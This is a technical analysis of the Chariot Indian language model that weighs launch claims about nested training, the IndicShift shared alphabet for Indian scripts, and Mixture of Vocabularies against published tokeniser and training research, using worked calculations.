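*Elastic Selective Spectral Hybrids for Train-Once, Export-Many Budgeted Inference* (2026), which has the closest published comparison of GPU time, shows how much overheads can matter. It compares one shared run that produces four model sizes with four independent runs on the same type of GPU. The shared run took 53.9 GPU-hours and the independent runs an estimated 101.4, so sharing saved 46.9% of the time, equivalent to an 88% gain in speed. That is better than Chariot's figure, mainly because the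 smaller models in the comparison took relatively long to train. Even the smallest took 14.55 hours, against 35.52 for the full-size model.

But the shared run took 52% more compute than training the full-size model alone. With the same overhead, Chariot's nested run would take about 6.1 units instead of four, and the gain in speed would fall from 61% to 6%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the shared run included an extra refinement stage and used a different architecture from the independent models. Still, Chariot's two smaller models take little compute to train compared with its largest, so nesting can't save much, and a moderate overhead would cancel most of the saving.

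The gain from nesting also depends on the baseline. Developers can train smaller models on less text. If each separate model got tokens in proportion to its active parameters, the smaller two would add only about a fifth to the compute needed for the largest, and nesting could gain at most 22%. Developers can also avoid separate pre-training by cutting down a finished large model and retraining the result to imitate the original. *Star Elastic* (2026) treats an earlier method of this kind, Minitron, as the main one to improve on, and points out that it needs more training tokens as the number of models grows. Pre-training each model from scratch usually takes more compute than cutting down a large one, so it is an easier baseline to improve on.

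Nested training appears to save only a modest amount of money at Indian prices. Suppose Chariot trained on ten trillion tokens, a plausible number for a current model of this size. At six operations per token for each active parameter, the nested run would need 2.4 × 10²³ operations. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, roughly what a well-run NVIDIA H100 manages, would take about 167,000 hours. At the Mission's rate of ₹65 an hour, that costs ₹1.08 crore, or about $135,000. Training the three models separately would take about 100,000 more GPU-hours and add roughly $80,000. Experiments and failed runs would raise the total, but a company that wanted three models could have afforded to train them separately.

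### Are nested models as good as separate ones?

The launch reports include no comparison between Chariot's nested models and separately trained ones, so they don't show whether the faster training produces worse models. Evidence from published work on similar models is mixed.

In the original MatFormer work, the language models matched independently trained ones on perplexity and on accuracy in tests with one worked example. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average penalty. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

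Prefix-LM compares 12 nested sizes trained together with the same sizes trained separately, and its results are less favourable to nesting. On the same number of tokens, the nested models were worse, although the gap was smaller than with Slimmable, an older nesting method. After 20 billion tokens of joint training, however, all 12 outperformed counterparts trained alone on 2.5 billion tokens each, and the joint run still used a smaller training budget than the separate runs combined.

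This matters for Chariot because its 62% matches a comparison on equal tokens, the setting where Prefix-LM found a penalty. A nested run could make up the lost quality by training for longer, but that would reduce the speed gain. The gain would drop from 61% to 46% if Chariot's models needed 10% more tokens to catch up, and would disappear if they needed 61% more.

Chariot's range of sizes is also unusually wide. In Star Elastic and each ShellElastic experiment, the largest model has about two and a half times as many parameters as the smallest. Chariot's largest has 14 times as many as its smallest, or five times if only active parameters count. This wider range could make nesting work better or worse. The largest model has plenty of parameters that it doesn't share with the smallest, so nesting may reduce its quality very little. The smallest shares all of its parameters with the larger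 models, so its quality will probably suffer most, which is unfortunate if it's the one most people would have on their phones.

It is also unclear whether developers could extract models of sizes between the three. *MatFormer* reports hundreds of usable smaller models from one training run. In *Telescopic Language Models*, models trained at only a few fixed sizes failed at every size in between, with perplexities from 100 to 100,000, no better than chance. The difference may be partly because that method nests by depth, forming smaller models from only the first layers, whereas MatFormer nests by width. If Chariot's method behaves like the fixed-size models, a developer with room for three billion parameters would have to use the 1.7-billion version.

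After training, nesting does let a server store all three models in the space of the largest, which already contains the other two. Star Elastic fits versions with 12, 23 and 30 billion parameters into 58.9 gigabytes, against 126.1 for separate copies. Chariot would save much less because its smaller models take up little space. At 16 bits, its three models would need 21.4 gigabytes instead of 26.3.

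A more useful benefit may be faster text generation. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Drafting takes little compute, so the pair works faster than the large model alone if the large model accepts enough of the drafted tokens. MatFormer's nested models sped up generation this way. Chariot's three sizes would suit the technique, but the coverage doesn't mention it.

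### What the launch coverage leaves out

The number of training tokens is probably the most important missing figure for the language model. Two models with the same design can differ greatly if one was trained on ten times as much text. The token count would also show whether Chariot trained the smallest model on enough text to make up for its size.

The make-up of the training text is also missing. The share of each language would indicate how well the model is likely to write Odia or Punjabi, which have much less text online than Hindi. Developers who want to use the model commercially would need to know where the text came from and whether it includes copyrighted books or the output of other companies' models.

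At the time of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Puri wrote in *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA* that Chariot was using NeMo, NVIDIA's framework for building AI models, to develop a speech model with eight billion parameters. Chariot may well have used NeMo for the language model too, but Puri doesn't mention that model, or the type and number of GPUs.

The available information does not include the models' context length, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. A model limited to 4,000 tokens can answer questions about a letter, while one with a limit of 100,000 can work through a long court judgment. Longer contexts need more working memory, so the limit might differ between the server and phone versions.

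The coverage doesn't say whether Chariot trained the model to follow instructions, either, and the ministry's statement describes only pre-training. Developers need to know, because a model that has only been pre-trained continues text. If asked for the capital of Odisha, it may answer, or it may produce a list of similar quiz questions. Turning it into an assistant takes further training on examples of good answers, usually followed by training that rewards the better of several responses.

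There are no text benchmark scores for mathematics, coding, general knowledge, translation or reading comprehension, in English or any Indian language. The closest available figure is the ministry's 5% to 8% improvement on Indian languages from IndicShift, which measures the effect of one technique rather than the finished model's performance.

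## IndicShift: one alphabet for twelve Indian scripts

IndicShift is an alphabet of 350 letters that stand for 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts. IANS, relaying the ministry's statement, reports that IndicShift needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens for Indian text than "OpenAI's GPT tokeniser" and improves model performance on Indian languages by 5% to 8% for the same amount of computing.

### Why Indian text takes more tokens

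UTF-8, the usual way to store text as bytes, uses one byte for an English letter and three for a character in any of the nine scripts that Chariot's ten Indian languages use. The Hindi letter न (*na*), for example, is the bytes E0 A4 A8. A byte-level tokeniser therefore starts with whole letters in English, but needs two merges to form one letter in Hindi. If its training sample contains too little text in a script, it never learns those merges and uses three tokens for every character.

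This happens to Odia in some tokenisers. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* gives the example of a 37-character Odia sentence meaning "Odia is the official language of Odisha state". The paper's own tokeniser splits it into 21 tokens, while the tokeniser from Mistral-Nemo, a French model, splits it into 99. Sarvam reused the Mistral-Nemo tokeniser for its model Sarvam-M. Both tokenisers have 131,072 vocabulary entries, but Mistral-Nemo's has none for Odia characters.

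Another cause is that most tokenisers cut text into chunks, roughly words, before merging, and then merge only within a chunk. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, point out that the rule in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, treats Indian vowel signs as non-letters and splits words at them. The Hindi word नाम (*nām*, "name") consists of न, the vowel sign ा and म. That rule splits it into three chunks, so it can't become a single token however much Hindi text the tokeniser is trained on.

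Developers can easily miss the problem. Tokenisers used to replace unfamiliar characters with an "unknown" marker, so a high count was a warning sign. A tokeniser that can fall back on bytes never needs the marker. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) reports that TinyLlama, a small open model, produced no unknown tokens on Odia text, although 93.6% of its tokens carried no lexical content.

### What the extra tokens cost

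The standard measure is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) defines it as the number of tokens in a test text divided by the number of words, where a word is anything between two spaces.

Fertility works well for comparing tokenisers on one language but poorly for comparing languages, because some pack more into a word. Malayalam often attaches endings where Hindi uses separate words. The tokeniser of Sarvam's 30- and 105-billion-parameter models has a fertility of 1.39 in Hindi and 2.94 in Malayalam, so Malayalam seems to need more than twice as many tokens for the same text. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* avoids this problem by counting tokens for the same 2,009 sentences in each language and dividing by the English count. The sentences come from FLORES-200, a set of professional translations into about 200 languages. On this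 measure Hindi scores 1.31 and Malayalam 1.62, a much smaller gap.

The table gives these ratios for Chariot's ten Indian languages. OpenAI used cl100k_base for GPT-4, and has used o200k_base since GPT-4o.

| Language | cl100k_base | o200k_base | Sarvam-30B/105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 1.39 |
| Telugu | 8.32 | 1.94 | 1.46 |
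| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Gujarati | 7.67 | 1.79 | 1.49 |
| Kannada | 8.87 | 1.98 | 1.52 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Malayalam | 8.94 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| Punjabi | 7.92 | 2.62 | 1.54 |

If a provider charges the same for every token, the ratio is also the price ratio. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* works through a customer-support bot that handles 100,000 chats a month, each with 800 tokens in and 400 out when the chat is in English. At GPT-4o's list prices, the bot would cost ₹56,640 a month in English, ₹89,145 in Hindi and ₹283,601 in Odia. With Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, it would cost about ₹3,600 in English and ₹5,100 in Odia. The price per token matters more in this example than the number of tokens, since the English bot costs about 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam's model.

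Extra tokens also fill the context window faster. With o200k_base, a context window that holds 100 pages of English would hold about 64 pages of Hindi or 20 of Odia.

For someone running a small model on a phone, the main drawback is slower output. At ten tokens a second, a phone would write about six words of Hindi a second with o200k_base but only one and a half of Odia. This is probably the most relevant drawback for Chariot's smaller models.

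### How one letter can stand for nine characters

The nine scripts mostly keep the letters of Brahmi, their common ancestor, in the same order: *ka*, *kha*, *ga*, *gha* and so on. The Unicode standard gives each of the nine a block of 128 numbered positions and lays the blocks out in parallel. The letter *ka* is always at the same place in its block:

| Script | *ka* | Unicode number (hexadecimal) |
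|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | क | 0915 |
| Bengali | ক | 0995 |
| Gurmukhi | ਕ | 0A15 |
| Gujarati | ક | 0A95 |
| Odia | କ | 0B15 |
| Tamil | க | 0B95 |
| Telugu | క | 0C15 |
| Kannada | ಕ | 0C95 |
| Malayalam | ക | 0D15 |

Each number is 80 higher than the one above it in hexadecimal, which is 128 in ordinary decimal numbers. The simplest possible shared alphabet therefore needs only a subtraction and a division:

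1. Subtract 0900, where the Devanagari block begins, from the character's number.
2. Divide the result by 128.
3. The whole part of the answer identifies the script, and the remainder identifies the letter.

For Devanagari *ka* the subtraction leaves 21, so the script is 0 and the letter is 21. For Bengali *ka* it leaves 149, which is 1 × 128 + 21, and for Tamil *ka* it leaves 661, which is 5 × 128 + 21, so the scripts are 1 and 5 and the letter is 21 in both.

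The same method works for whole words. "Name" is नाम in Hindi, নাম in Bengali, નામ in Gujarati and ନାମ in Odia, and all four become the letters 40, 62 and 46. A tokeniser trained on the original scripts counts these as four unrelated sequences. If each occurs 500 times in the sample and a sequence needs 1,500 occurrences to enter the vocabulary, none of the four would qualify separately. In the shared alphabet they count as one sequence with 2,000 occurrences, which would qualify. Odia gains the most because it has the least text.

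The vocabulary also needs one entry for the word instead of four, and the language model has one set of parameters for that entry. The model can then use what it learns about the word from Hindi text when it processes Odia text. According to IANS, the ministry says the purpose of IndicShift is to let models use similarities across languages rather than treat each script independently.

Saving entries matters because, in a vocabulary of fixed size, giving more entries to some languages leaves fewer for others. Arimbur and colleagues at Havon AI in Mumbai tried to improve their tokeniser on 44 languages where it needed more tokens than GPT-4o's by tripling the amount of text in those languages. The tokeniser moved ahead of GPT-4o's on 33 more languages but fell behind on eight others, and its results on Indian languages got worse. Sarvam-1, an earlier Sarvam model, shows the same trade-off.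 It devotes 73% of its 68,096 entries to Indian scripts and needs 1.43 tokens per English word, compared with about 1.24 for most rivals. A shared alphabet could ease the trade-off, which would fit the ministry's claim that IndicShift maintained performance in English and code.

### Where do 350 letters come from?

Chariot's mapping must involve more than the arithmetic above. That method would need at most 128 letters for all nine scripts, because each block has 128 positions. IndicShift has 350 letters, and each stands for only 2.9 characters on average.

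The three remaining scripts probably account for many of the others. vivekvar's *indictok-256k* describes a tokeniser that covers India's 22 scheduled languages in 12 scripts. If IndicShift's 12 are the same, they include Perso-Arabic, Ol Chiki (for Santali) and Meitei Mayek (for Manipuri). None of these follows the parallel layout, so many of their characters would need their own letters.

Chariot may also have deliberately kept some characters separate, because letters at the same position in two blocks do not always sound alike and some scripts have letters with no counterpart elsewhere. Some of the 350 could instead stand for frequent combinations of characters. The launch coverage gives no examples from the mapping.

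### Getting the original script back

Letter 21 could be any of nine characters, so a model that works in shared letters needs another way to know which script to write. A marker at the start of a passage would be enough. For the word নাম, the tokeniser would produce a marker for Bengali followed by the letters 40, 62 and 46. To restore the first character, software would start at hexadecimal 0900, then add 128 for one block and 40 for the letter, which gives hexadecimal 09A8, the number for ন.

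The number of extra tokens depends on how often markers appear. One marker in a 500-word article makes no practical difference, but one before every word would raise a Hindi fertility of 1.39 to 2.39 and cancel most of the benefit. A sensible design would add a marker only where the script changes. English words in a Hindi sentence would not need one, because Latin letters have their own entries.

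When generating text, the model would have to produce the marker before the first word. A wrong marker would put the whole passage in the wrong script.

Neither IANS nor Faisal mentions a marker, so it's unclear whether Chariot uses one. Software could instead store the script as a setting for each document, or add a small script signal to every token's list of numbers. The name IndicShift would fit either a marker that works like a shift key or the subtraction described above. The ministry calls IndicShift open-source, so its code should show which method it uses and how the shared alphabet works with Chariot's division of the vocabulary into 11 groups. If the groups follow languages, a shared entry such as "name" would belong in several of them.

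### Earlier attempts to unify the scripts

The idea is older than Unicode's use in India. ISCII, an Indian standard from 1991, gave *ka* the same code in every script it covered and used a separate code to switch between scripts. Unicode gave each script its own codes, but its model for Devanagari and similar scripts is based on ISCII, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Indic Scripts and Languages*. Their Unicode blocks therefore run in parallel. A shared alphabet with markers would largely return to ISCII's approach.

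Machine translation researchers have also tried using a single script, usually by converting every Indian script to Devanagari before training. One project on 11 Indian languages found that a shared vocabulary helped significantly. Other script conversion experiments had less clear results. Speech researchers often go further and convert everything to a phonetic alphabet.

Most of the Indian teams that worked on tokenisers in 2026 kept the scripts separate. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* adds 32,000 entries for eight Indian languages to an existing vocabulary of 131,072. It rejects a completely new tokeniser because that would have broken the mapping its base model had already learned. Gnani.ai's *Building a State-of-the-Art Indic Tokenizer for Nemotron 3 Nano* similarly extends the tokeniser of an NVIDIA model for more than 22 Indian languages. *AdaptTok-Indic* (2026) takes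 almost the opposite approach to Chariot. Its system, trained on Bengali and Hindi, learns where to cut words and takes the script into account when it does so.

Chariot avoided this problem by training from scratch, but developers who want to add IndicShift to an existing model would face it.

### 2.5 times fewer tokens than which tokeniser?

The comparison is hard to interpret because OpenAI has published several tokenisers and the ministry didn't name one in its statement. Hindi needs 378% more tokens than English with cl100k_base but 57% more with the newer o200k_base, which removes 85% of the extra tokens. For Odia, it removes 65%.

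OpenAI's o200k_base already uses 2.5 to 4.6 times fewer tokens than cl100k_base on each of Chariot's ten Indian languages. If Chariot measured IndicShift's best result, 2.5 times fewer tokens, against cl100k_base, then IndicShift would at most match o200k_base on Odia and would use more tokens on the other nine. It would be odd to announce such a weak result for a new alphabet.

The claim would be more impressive if the comparison were with o200k_base, but then it could not be true of every language. The next table gives fertility on FLORES-200 as measured for *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*. The last row is hypothetical and shows the fertility if a tokenizer used 2.5 times fewer tokens than o200k_base.

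| Tokeniser | Vocabulary | Hindi | Tamil | Punjabi | Odia | Mean of 11 Indian languages | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B/105B | 262,144 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 1.63 | 1.97 | 2.14 | 1.24 |
| Sarvam-1 | 68,096 | 1.40 | 2.16 | 1.68 | 2.33 | 2.30 | 1.43 |
| BrahmicTokenizer-131K | 131,072 | 1.64 | 3.12 | 2.60 | 4.13 | 2.84 | 1.24 |
| o200k_base | 200,019 | 1.64 | 3.15 | 2.72 | 6.79 | 3.10 | 1.22 |
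| Mistral-Nemo / Sarvam-M | 131,072 | 1.94 | 3.59 | 3.20 | 18.18 | 4.87 | 1.27 |
| *o200k_base divided by 2.5* | | *0.66* | *1.26* | *1.09* | *2.72* | *1.24* | |

In Hindi, IndicShift would need two tokens for every three words, which is possible only if some tokens cover more than one word. Bengali would also need less than one token per word. Some tokenisers allow this. Arimbur and colleagues let merges cross spaces and cut token counts by 14.2% in Hindi and 3.0% in Marathi, which already joins many of its short function words to the noun or verb. But those savings are far too small to explain a factor of 2.5, and the launch coverage doesn't mention multi-word tokens.

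Sharing letters would not be enough for Hindi either. It lowers token counts mainly by making room in the vocabulary for more entries, which has a modest effect. When Arimbur and colleagues quadrupled one tokeniser's vocabulary from 65,536 to 262,144 entries, its median token count across 204 languages, relative to GPT-4o's, fell by 17%.

"Up to 2.5 times" most likely describes Odia, which o200k_base handles unusually badly. Havon's tokeniser with 262,144 entries uses 3.7 times fewer tokens than o200k_base on Odia, but only 1.2 to 1.8 times fewer on the other nine languages. Even Havon's largest tokeniser, with 524,288 entries, uses at most 2.2 times fewer tokens on any of those nine.

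If the best case is Odia, IndicShift would need about 2.7 tokens per word there, fewer than OpenAI's tokeniser but more than the Indian ones. Sarvam's 30- and 105-billion-parameter models, which have no shared alphabet, need 1.97. If the best case is Punjabi, IndicShift would need about 1.1 tokens per word, fewer than any tokeniser in the table. Faisal leaves out "up to" and gives 2.5 times as a general figure, but an average that high against o200k_base is very unlikely for the reasons above.

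Several other developers claim efficiency gains for their 2026 Indian tokenisers. vivekvar reports that its 256,000-entry tokeniser has 14% better average fertility than Sarvam's 30- and 105-billion-parameter models. Havon's tokeniser, which has 262,144 entries and no multi-word tokens, uses fewer tokens than Sarvam's on 22 of 25 Indian languages, with a median saving of 9%. Krutrim AI reports that its MUTANT-Indic improves average fertility by 39.5% over Llama 4, an American model, but that average includes English and code. Outside researchers could not test the tokeniser because Krutrim had not released it.

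These percentages do not give a reliable ranking, because the choice of test text alone can change fertility by about 10%. On IN22-Gen, another set of translated sentences, Sarvam's mean rises from 2.14 to 2.35 and o200k_base's from 3.10 to 3.37. The order of the tokenisers stays the same, so counting IndicShift's tokens on either set, including any script markers, would show where it ranks.

### What improved by 5% to 8%?

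The ministry's statement refers to "model performance", which could mean several things. If it means accuracy on a test, the gain of 5% to 8% could be relative or absolute. For a model that starts with 50% correct answers, a relative gain would give 52.5% to 54%, while a gain of five to eight percentage points would give 55% to 58%.

It could also mean the penalty for wrong predictions during training, which is easy to misread when two models use different tokenisers. Suppose one model's tokeniser splits a sentence into 30 tokens and its average penalty is 1.0 per token, for a total of 30. A second model with a more compact tokeniser splits the same sentence into 20 tokens at 1.4 each, for a total of 28. The second model predicts the sentence better because its total penalty is about 7% lower, even though its penalty per token is 40% higher. A fair comparison divides the total by something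 that doesn't depend on the tokeniser, such as the number of characters in the original text. It isn't clear from the coverage whether Chariot did this.

The condition "on the same compute" matters just as much, because a compact tokeniser lets a model train on more text with the same compute. Sarvam AI estimated in 2024 that the 2 trillion tokens it used for Sarvam-1 were equivalent to 6 to 8 trillion from other popular tokenisers. If IndicShift halved the tokens in Indian text, Chariot's model could train on twice as much of it without more compute, and might improve by 5% to 8% for that reason alone.

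That would still be a benefit, but it would run out sooner. Once a developer has used all the good Odia text, they can only repeat it, and a more compact tokeniser then adds little to what the model learns. Shared letters could still help by carrying knowledge over from Bengali or Hindi. To separate the two effects, Chariot could train one model with IndicShift and one without on the same text. The comparison model should also have a tokeniser trained on the same languages with the same number of entries. Otherwise the gain might only show that a tokeniser made for Indian languages works better than one that wasn't.

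Evidence from other languages suggests a gain of this size is plausible. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on exam questions in 16 African languages and found that higher fertility consistently predicted lower accuracy. But languages with high fertility usually also have little training text, which lowers accuracy whatever the tokeniser. Arimbur and colleagues make no claim about the quality of models that use their tokenisers, because earlier research found that using fewer tokens does not by itself produce a better model.

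A model may also cope better with word forms it has rarely seen if its tokeniser cuts words between morphemes, the meaningful parts such as stems and endings. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* found that even the tokeniser of Sarvam's two larger models placed only 34% of its cuts inside Hindi words at these boundaries, compared with 14% for a tokeniser that cuts after every character. A shared alphabet might help if related languages have the same endings, but nobody has published a test of this for IndicShift.

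### Same letters, different words

A shared alphabet also gives some unrelated words the same spelling. The Hindi word कल (*kal*) means "yesterday" or "tomorrow", depending on the sentence, while the Bengali word কল means "tap" or "machine". Both consist of *ka* and *la*, so they become identical in shared letters. A model has separate entries for them in the original scripts, but with shared letters it has to rely on the script marker or the surrounding words to tell them apart.

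Language models are good at this, since they already handle English words with several meanings, like "bank". Hindi and Marathi have the same problem even without conversion: both use Devanagari, and शिक्षा means "education" in Hindi but "punishment" in Marathi. The ambiguity probably matters little in a long passage. It may matter more in a two-word search query, or in Chariot's smallest model, which has fewer parameters for keeping meanings apart.

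The languages also share fewer words than one might expect from a common alphabet. Related words often differ in spelling even when the script is the same. "Name" is नाम in Hindi but नाव (*nāv*) in Marathi. Most everyday words in Hindi are unrelated to those in a Dravidian language such as Kannada, and the words the two share are mainly borrowed from Sanskrit.

Tamil spelling hides even some of those borrowings. Where Devanagari has separate letters for *ka*, *kha*, *ga* and *gha*, Tamil has only க, and readers tell how to pronounce it from its position and the word. Unicode leaves the other three positions in the Tamil block empty. "Mathematics" is गणित (*gaṇita*) in Hindi and கணிதம் (*kaṇitam*) in Tamil, so the words begin with different letters in the shared alphabet despite their common origin. Chariot could merge all four sounds into one letter to make such words match, but Hindi would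 then lose a distinction it needs, and software could not restore the original text. A careful mapping would keep the letters separate, though Tamil would gain less as a result.

### Scripts outside the parallel layout

If Perso-Arabic is among the 12 scripts, Urdu is the most obvious candidate for sharing an alphabet with Hindi, because the two languages are so close. It is also one of the hardest to convert. Urdu usually omits short vowels, so کل can be *kal* ("yesterday" or "tomorrow") or *kul* ("total"), which Hindi spells as कल and कुल. Choosing the right Hindi spelling requires context from the rest of the sentence, which software that converts one character at a time doesn't use. A simple mapping could match the consonants and long vowels, which would work for *nām* ("name") but not for many other words.

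Santali's script, Ol Chiki, shares little with the other scripts. Santali text needs 13.7 times as many tokens as English with o200k_base. Sarvam's 30- and 105-billion-parameter models reduce this ratio to 1.8 just by including Ol Chiki entries in the vocabulary. For a script like this, a common alphabet has no benefit over ordinary merges.

### Hindi in Latin letters

*The Art of Breaking Words* (2025) notes that native scripts dominate government documents, literature and academic writing in India, while informal messages increasingly use Latin letters. IndicShift has nothing to convert in a message like "kal milte hain" ("see you tomorrow"), because it contains no Indian characters.

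Current tokenisers need moderately more tokens for such text than for English. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* measured the difference on PHINC, a set of 13,732 social media posts in Hinglish (Hindi in Latin letters, often mixed with English) with human translations into English. The posts needed 28% more tokens than their translations with o200k_base, 20% more with the tokeniser of Sarvam's two larger models and 49% more with Sarvam-1's. Part of the difference arises because the Hinglish posts also had 8% more words. Romanised Marathi appears to need more tokens per word than romanised Hindi. On a separate set of posts, it took 2.14 with o200k_base, against 1.45 for romanised Hindi.

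Sarvam-1's tokeniser is a warning for Chariot because it is very efficient in Indian scripts but the least efficient of those tested on Hinglish. On Wikipedia text in nine Indian languages, it needed 55% to 86% more tokens for the Latin-script version than for the original. In most languages, o200k_base needed about the same number of tokens for both versions.

Converting romanised Hindi into the shared alphabet would be hard for Chariot because people spell it inconsistently. "No" may be *nahin*, *nahi* or *nhi*, and a word like "main" could be English or the Hindi for "I". It is simpler to include romanised text when training the tokeniser. Arimbur and colleagues did this and got 1.39 tokens per word on PHINC's Hinglish posts, against 1.53 for the tokeniser of Sarvam's two larger models and 1.61 for o200k_base. Some of that gain must come from their multi-word tokens, because English improved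 as well.

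## Mixture of Vocabularies: scoring fewer words at a time

Mixture of Vocabularies divides the language model's vocabulary into 11 groups and scores only the relevant group when the model chooses its next token. Faisal reports that this made training 38% faster. The speedup comes from the last step of the calculation, which takes an unusual amount of computation in a model that writes many languages.

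### The last step of a language model

After its final layer, a transformer has a list of numbers that represents the text so far. An output table holds another list of the same length for every token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies the two lists together, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for that token. A function called the softmax then turns all the scores into probabilities:

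*P*(token) = *e*^(score of the token) ÷ sum of *e*^(score) over the whole vocabulary

With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the sum covers the whole vocabulary, the model has to score every token to find the probability of one.

The number of multiplications is the length of the list (the model's width) times the size of the vocabulary. *Strategies for Training Large Vocabulary Neural Language Models* (2015) identifies the output table as a bottleneck in training and gives 100,000 words and a width of 1,024 as typical settings, which means 102 million multiplications per word. Models have since gained many more layers, so the last step takes a smaller share of the work in most of them, but it still matters in small models and those with very large vocabularies.

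Multilingual models are usually in the second category. An entry for a common Hindi word doesn't help with Tamil, so each language needs thousands of its own entries. *Allocating Large Vocabulary Capacity for Cross-lingual Language Model Pre-training* (2021) makes the same point about models that cover many languages. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained mostly on English, has about 50,000 entries, while Sarvam's two larger models have 262,144.

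### Choosing a group first

The standard way to avoid scoring everything is to split the probability in two:

*P*(token) = *P*(group) × *P*(token given group)

The model scores the 11 groups, then only the tokens in one of them. If it gives the Hindi group a probability of 0.9 and a word within that group 0.2, the word's overall probability is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The formula itself loses no accuracy, since any set of token probabilities can be factored this way.

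The idea is about as old as neural language models. A class-based softmax assigns each word to one class and predicts the class before the word. *Fast and Simple Mixture of Softmaxes with BPE and Hybrid-LightRNN* (2018) reviews several later versions. Morin and Bengio's 2005 hierarchical softmax used a tree of classes built from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. In 2009, Mnih and Hinton learned the tree by clustering. With adaptive softmax, from 2016, the model always scores a short list of frequent words and one entry for each group of rarer words. It scores the words within a group only when it needs to.

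Chariot's method seems to belong to this family, but neither Rodríguez Delis nor Faisal explains how Chariot formed the groups or whether it uses this formula.

### How much work the groups save

Chariot's vocabulary size and model width are not in the launch coverage, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the width is 2,048 and the vocabulary has 220,000 entries in 11 equal groups of 20,000:

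- Scoring the whole vocabulary takes 2,048 × 220,000 = 450.6 million multiplications per token.
- Scoring the 11 groups and then one group's tokens takes 2,048 × 20,011 = 41.0 million.

Using groups saves about 410 million multiplications, or 91% of those in the last step. How much this speeds up the whole model depends on how much other work the model does. The figures in the table are based on one multiplication per active parameter. They also rest on the assumptions that all three versions have the same width and that their parameter counts include the output table.

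| Version | Whole vocabulary (millions) | One group (millions) | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 billion (4 billion active) | 4,000 | 3,590 | 11% |
| 1.7 billion | 1,700 | 1,290 | 32% |
| 745 million | 745 | 335 | 122% |

The smallest model gains most because the last step is 60% of its work, compared with 11% for the largest. The models could plausibly have equal widths if Chariot nests them as MatFormer does, by shrinking only the feed-forward blocks. A separately designed model of 745 million parameters would probably be narrower. At a width of 1,024, it would gain 38%. This matches the reported figure only by coincidence, because the vocabulary size is invented.

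Groups also save memory during training, when the software has to hold scores for thousands of tokens at once. At four bytes per score, the scores for a batch of 8,192 tokens take up 7.2 gigabytes with the whole vocabulary and about 0.7 gigabytes with one group per token.

The savings would be smaller if the groups were uneven. Suppose English had 60,000 entries and made up half the training text, while the other ten groups had 16,000 each. The model would then score 38,000 tokens on average instead of 20,000, and the saving in the last step would fall from 91% to 83%.

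Grouping also suits GPUs poorly, because they work best on one large multiplication and grouping replaces it with several smaller ones of different sizes. *Allocating Large Vocabulary Capacity for Cross-lingual Language Model Pre-training* rejects earlier softmax shortcuts that change the model's architecture, because they are poorly suited to either GPU training or multilingual models. Eleven large groups should be less of a problem for GPUs than a tree with thousands of branches, especially if most of a document's tokens fall into the same group.

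The method does not shrink the finished model, because any group might be needed next. In the example, the output table takes up 901 megabytes at 16 bits, which is a lot for a phone. *The Vocabulary Tax* (2026) examines deleting tokens that a particular user will never need. For a phone that handles only Thai and English, tokens from other scripts waste 1.93 gigabytes in Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model. A stricter rule keeps only the tokens in a sample of 2,000 lines per language and the pieces needed to build them, and removes 80% to 90% of the entries. If Chariot's groups follow languages, a developer with the weights could keep just the Hindi and English groups, which would shrink the example's table to 164 megabytes.

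### Which model trained 38% faster?

Faisal's article is the only source for the 38%, and it gives neither a model size nor a baseline. It lists the 38% separately from the 62% for Nested Training, but that doesn't show that Chariot measured the two separately. IANS, relaying the ministry's statement, mentions three innovations but describes only IndicShift and Nested Training.

A 38% gain would be high for the largest model alone, because the last step would have to account for about 30% of its work, nearly three times the share in the example. The figure is easier to reach in a nested run, where each of the three models needs its own scores for every token. With the example's numbers, such a run would take 4.9 billion multiplications per token with the whole vocabulary and 3.7 billion with groups, a gain of 33%.

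However, the same extra scoring that helps to explain the other figure makes the 62% harder to explain. Three separate runs would take 6.4 billion multiplications per token, so nesting alone would be less than a third faster. This suggests that the two figures come from different comparisons, or that Chariot calculated the 62% from parameter counts. Multiplying them to get a combined speed-up of 2.2 times would be unsafe.

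It is also unclear whether the faster training reduced the model's quality. A fair test would be to train the same model on the same text with and without groups, then compare the predictions.

### Does the model predict the group?

During training, the software already has the next token, so it can look up that token's group and score only that group, whether or not the model would have guessed that group. When the model writes, the next token doesn't exist yet, so something else has to choose the group.

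The model can predict the group, which takes 11 extra scores per token. Training then adds −log *P*(group) to the usual penalty, so that the model learns when each group is likely. Alternatively, the group can come from a label, such as the language of a training document or a setting the user chooses. This is simpler, but it limits the model to one group until the label changes.

The launch coverage doesn't specify which option Chariot uses. Chariot most likely takes the group from the data during training and predicts it when writing. The name "Mixture of Vocabularies" is weak evidence for this, because the router in a mixture of experts makes a similar selection.

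### Hindi sentences with English words

*The Art of Breaking Words* describes code-mixing, the use of more than one language in the same message, as common in Indian digital communication. Often one language supplies the grammar and another supplies some of the words, as in "मैं meeting में हूँ" ("I am in a meeting"), which is Hindi except for "meeting". *ChiEngMixBench* (2026), a test of Chinese-English mixing, takes this pattern from sociolinguistics.

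A fixed Hindi label would fail on this sentence. If "meeting" is not in the Hindi group, its probability is zero and the training penalty is infinite. Chariot could add common English words to the Hindi group or let the group change at every token.

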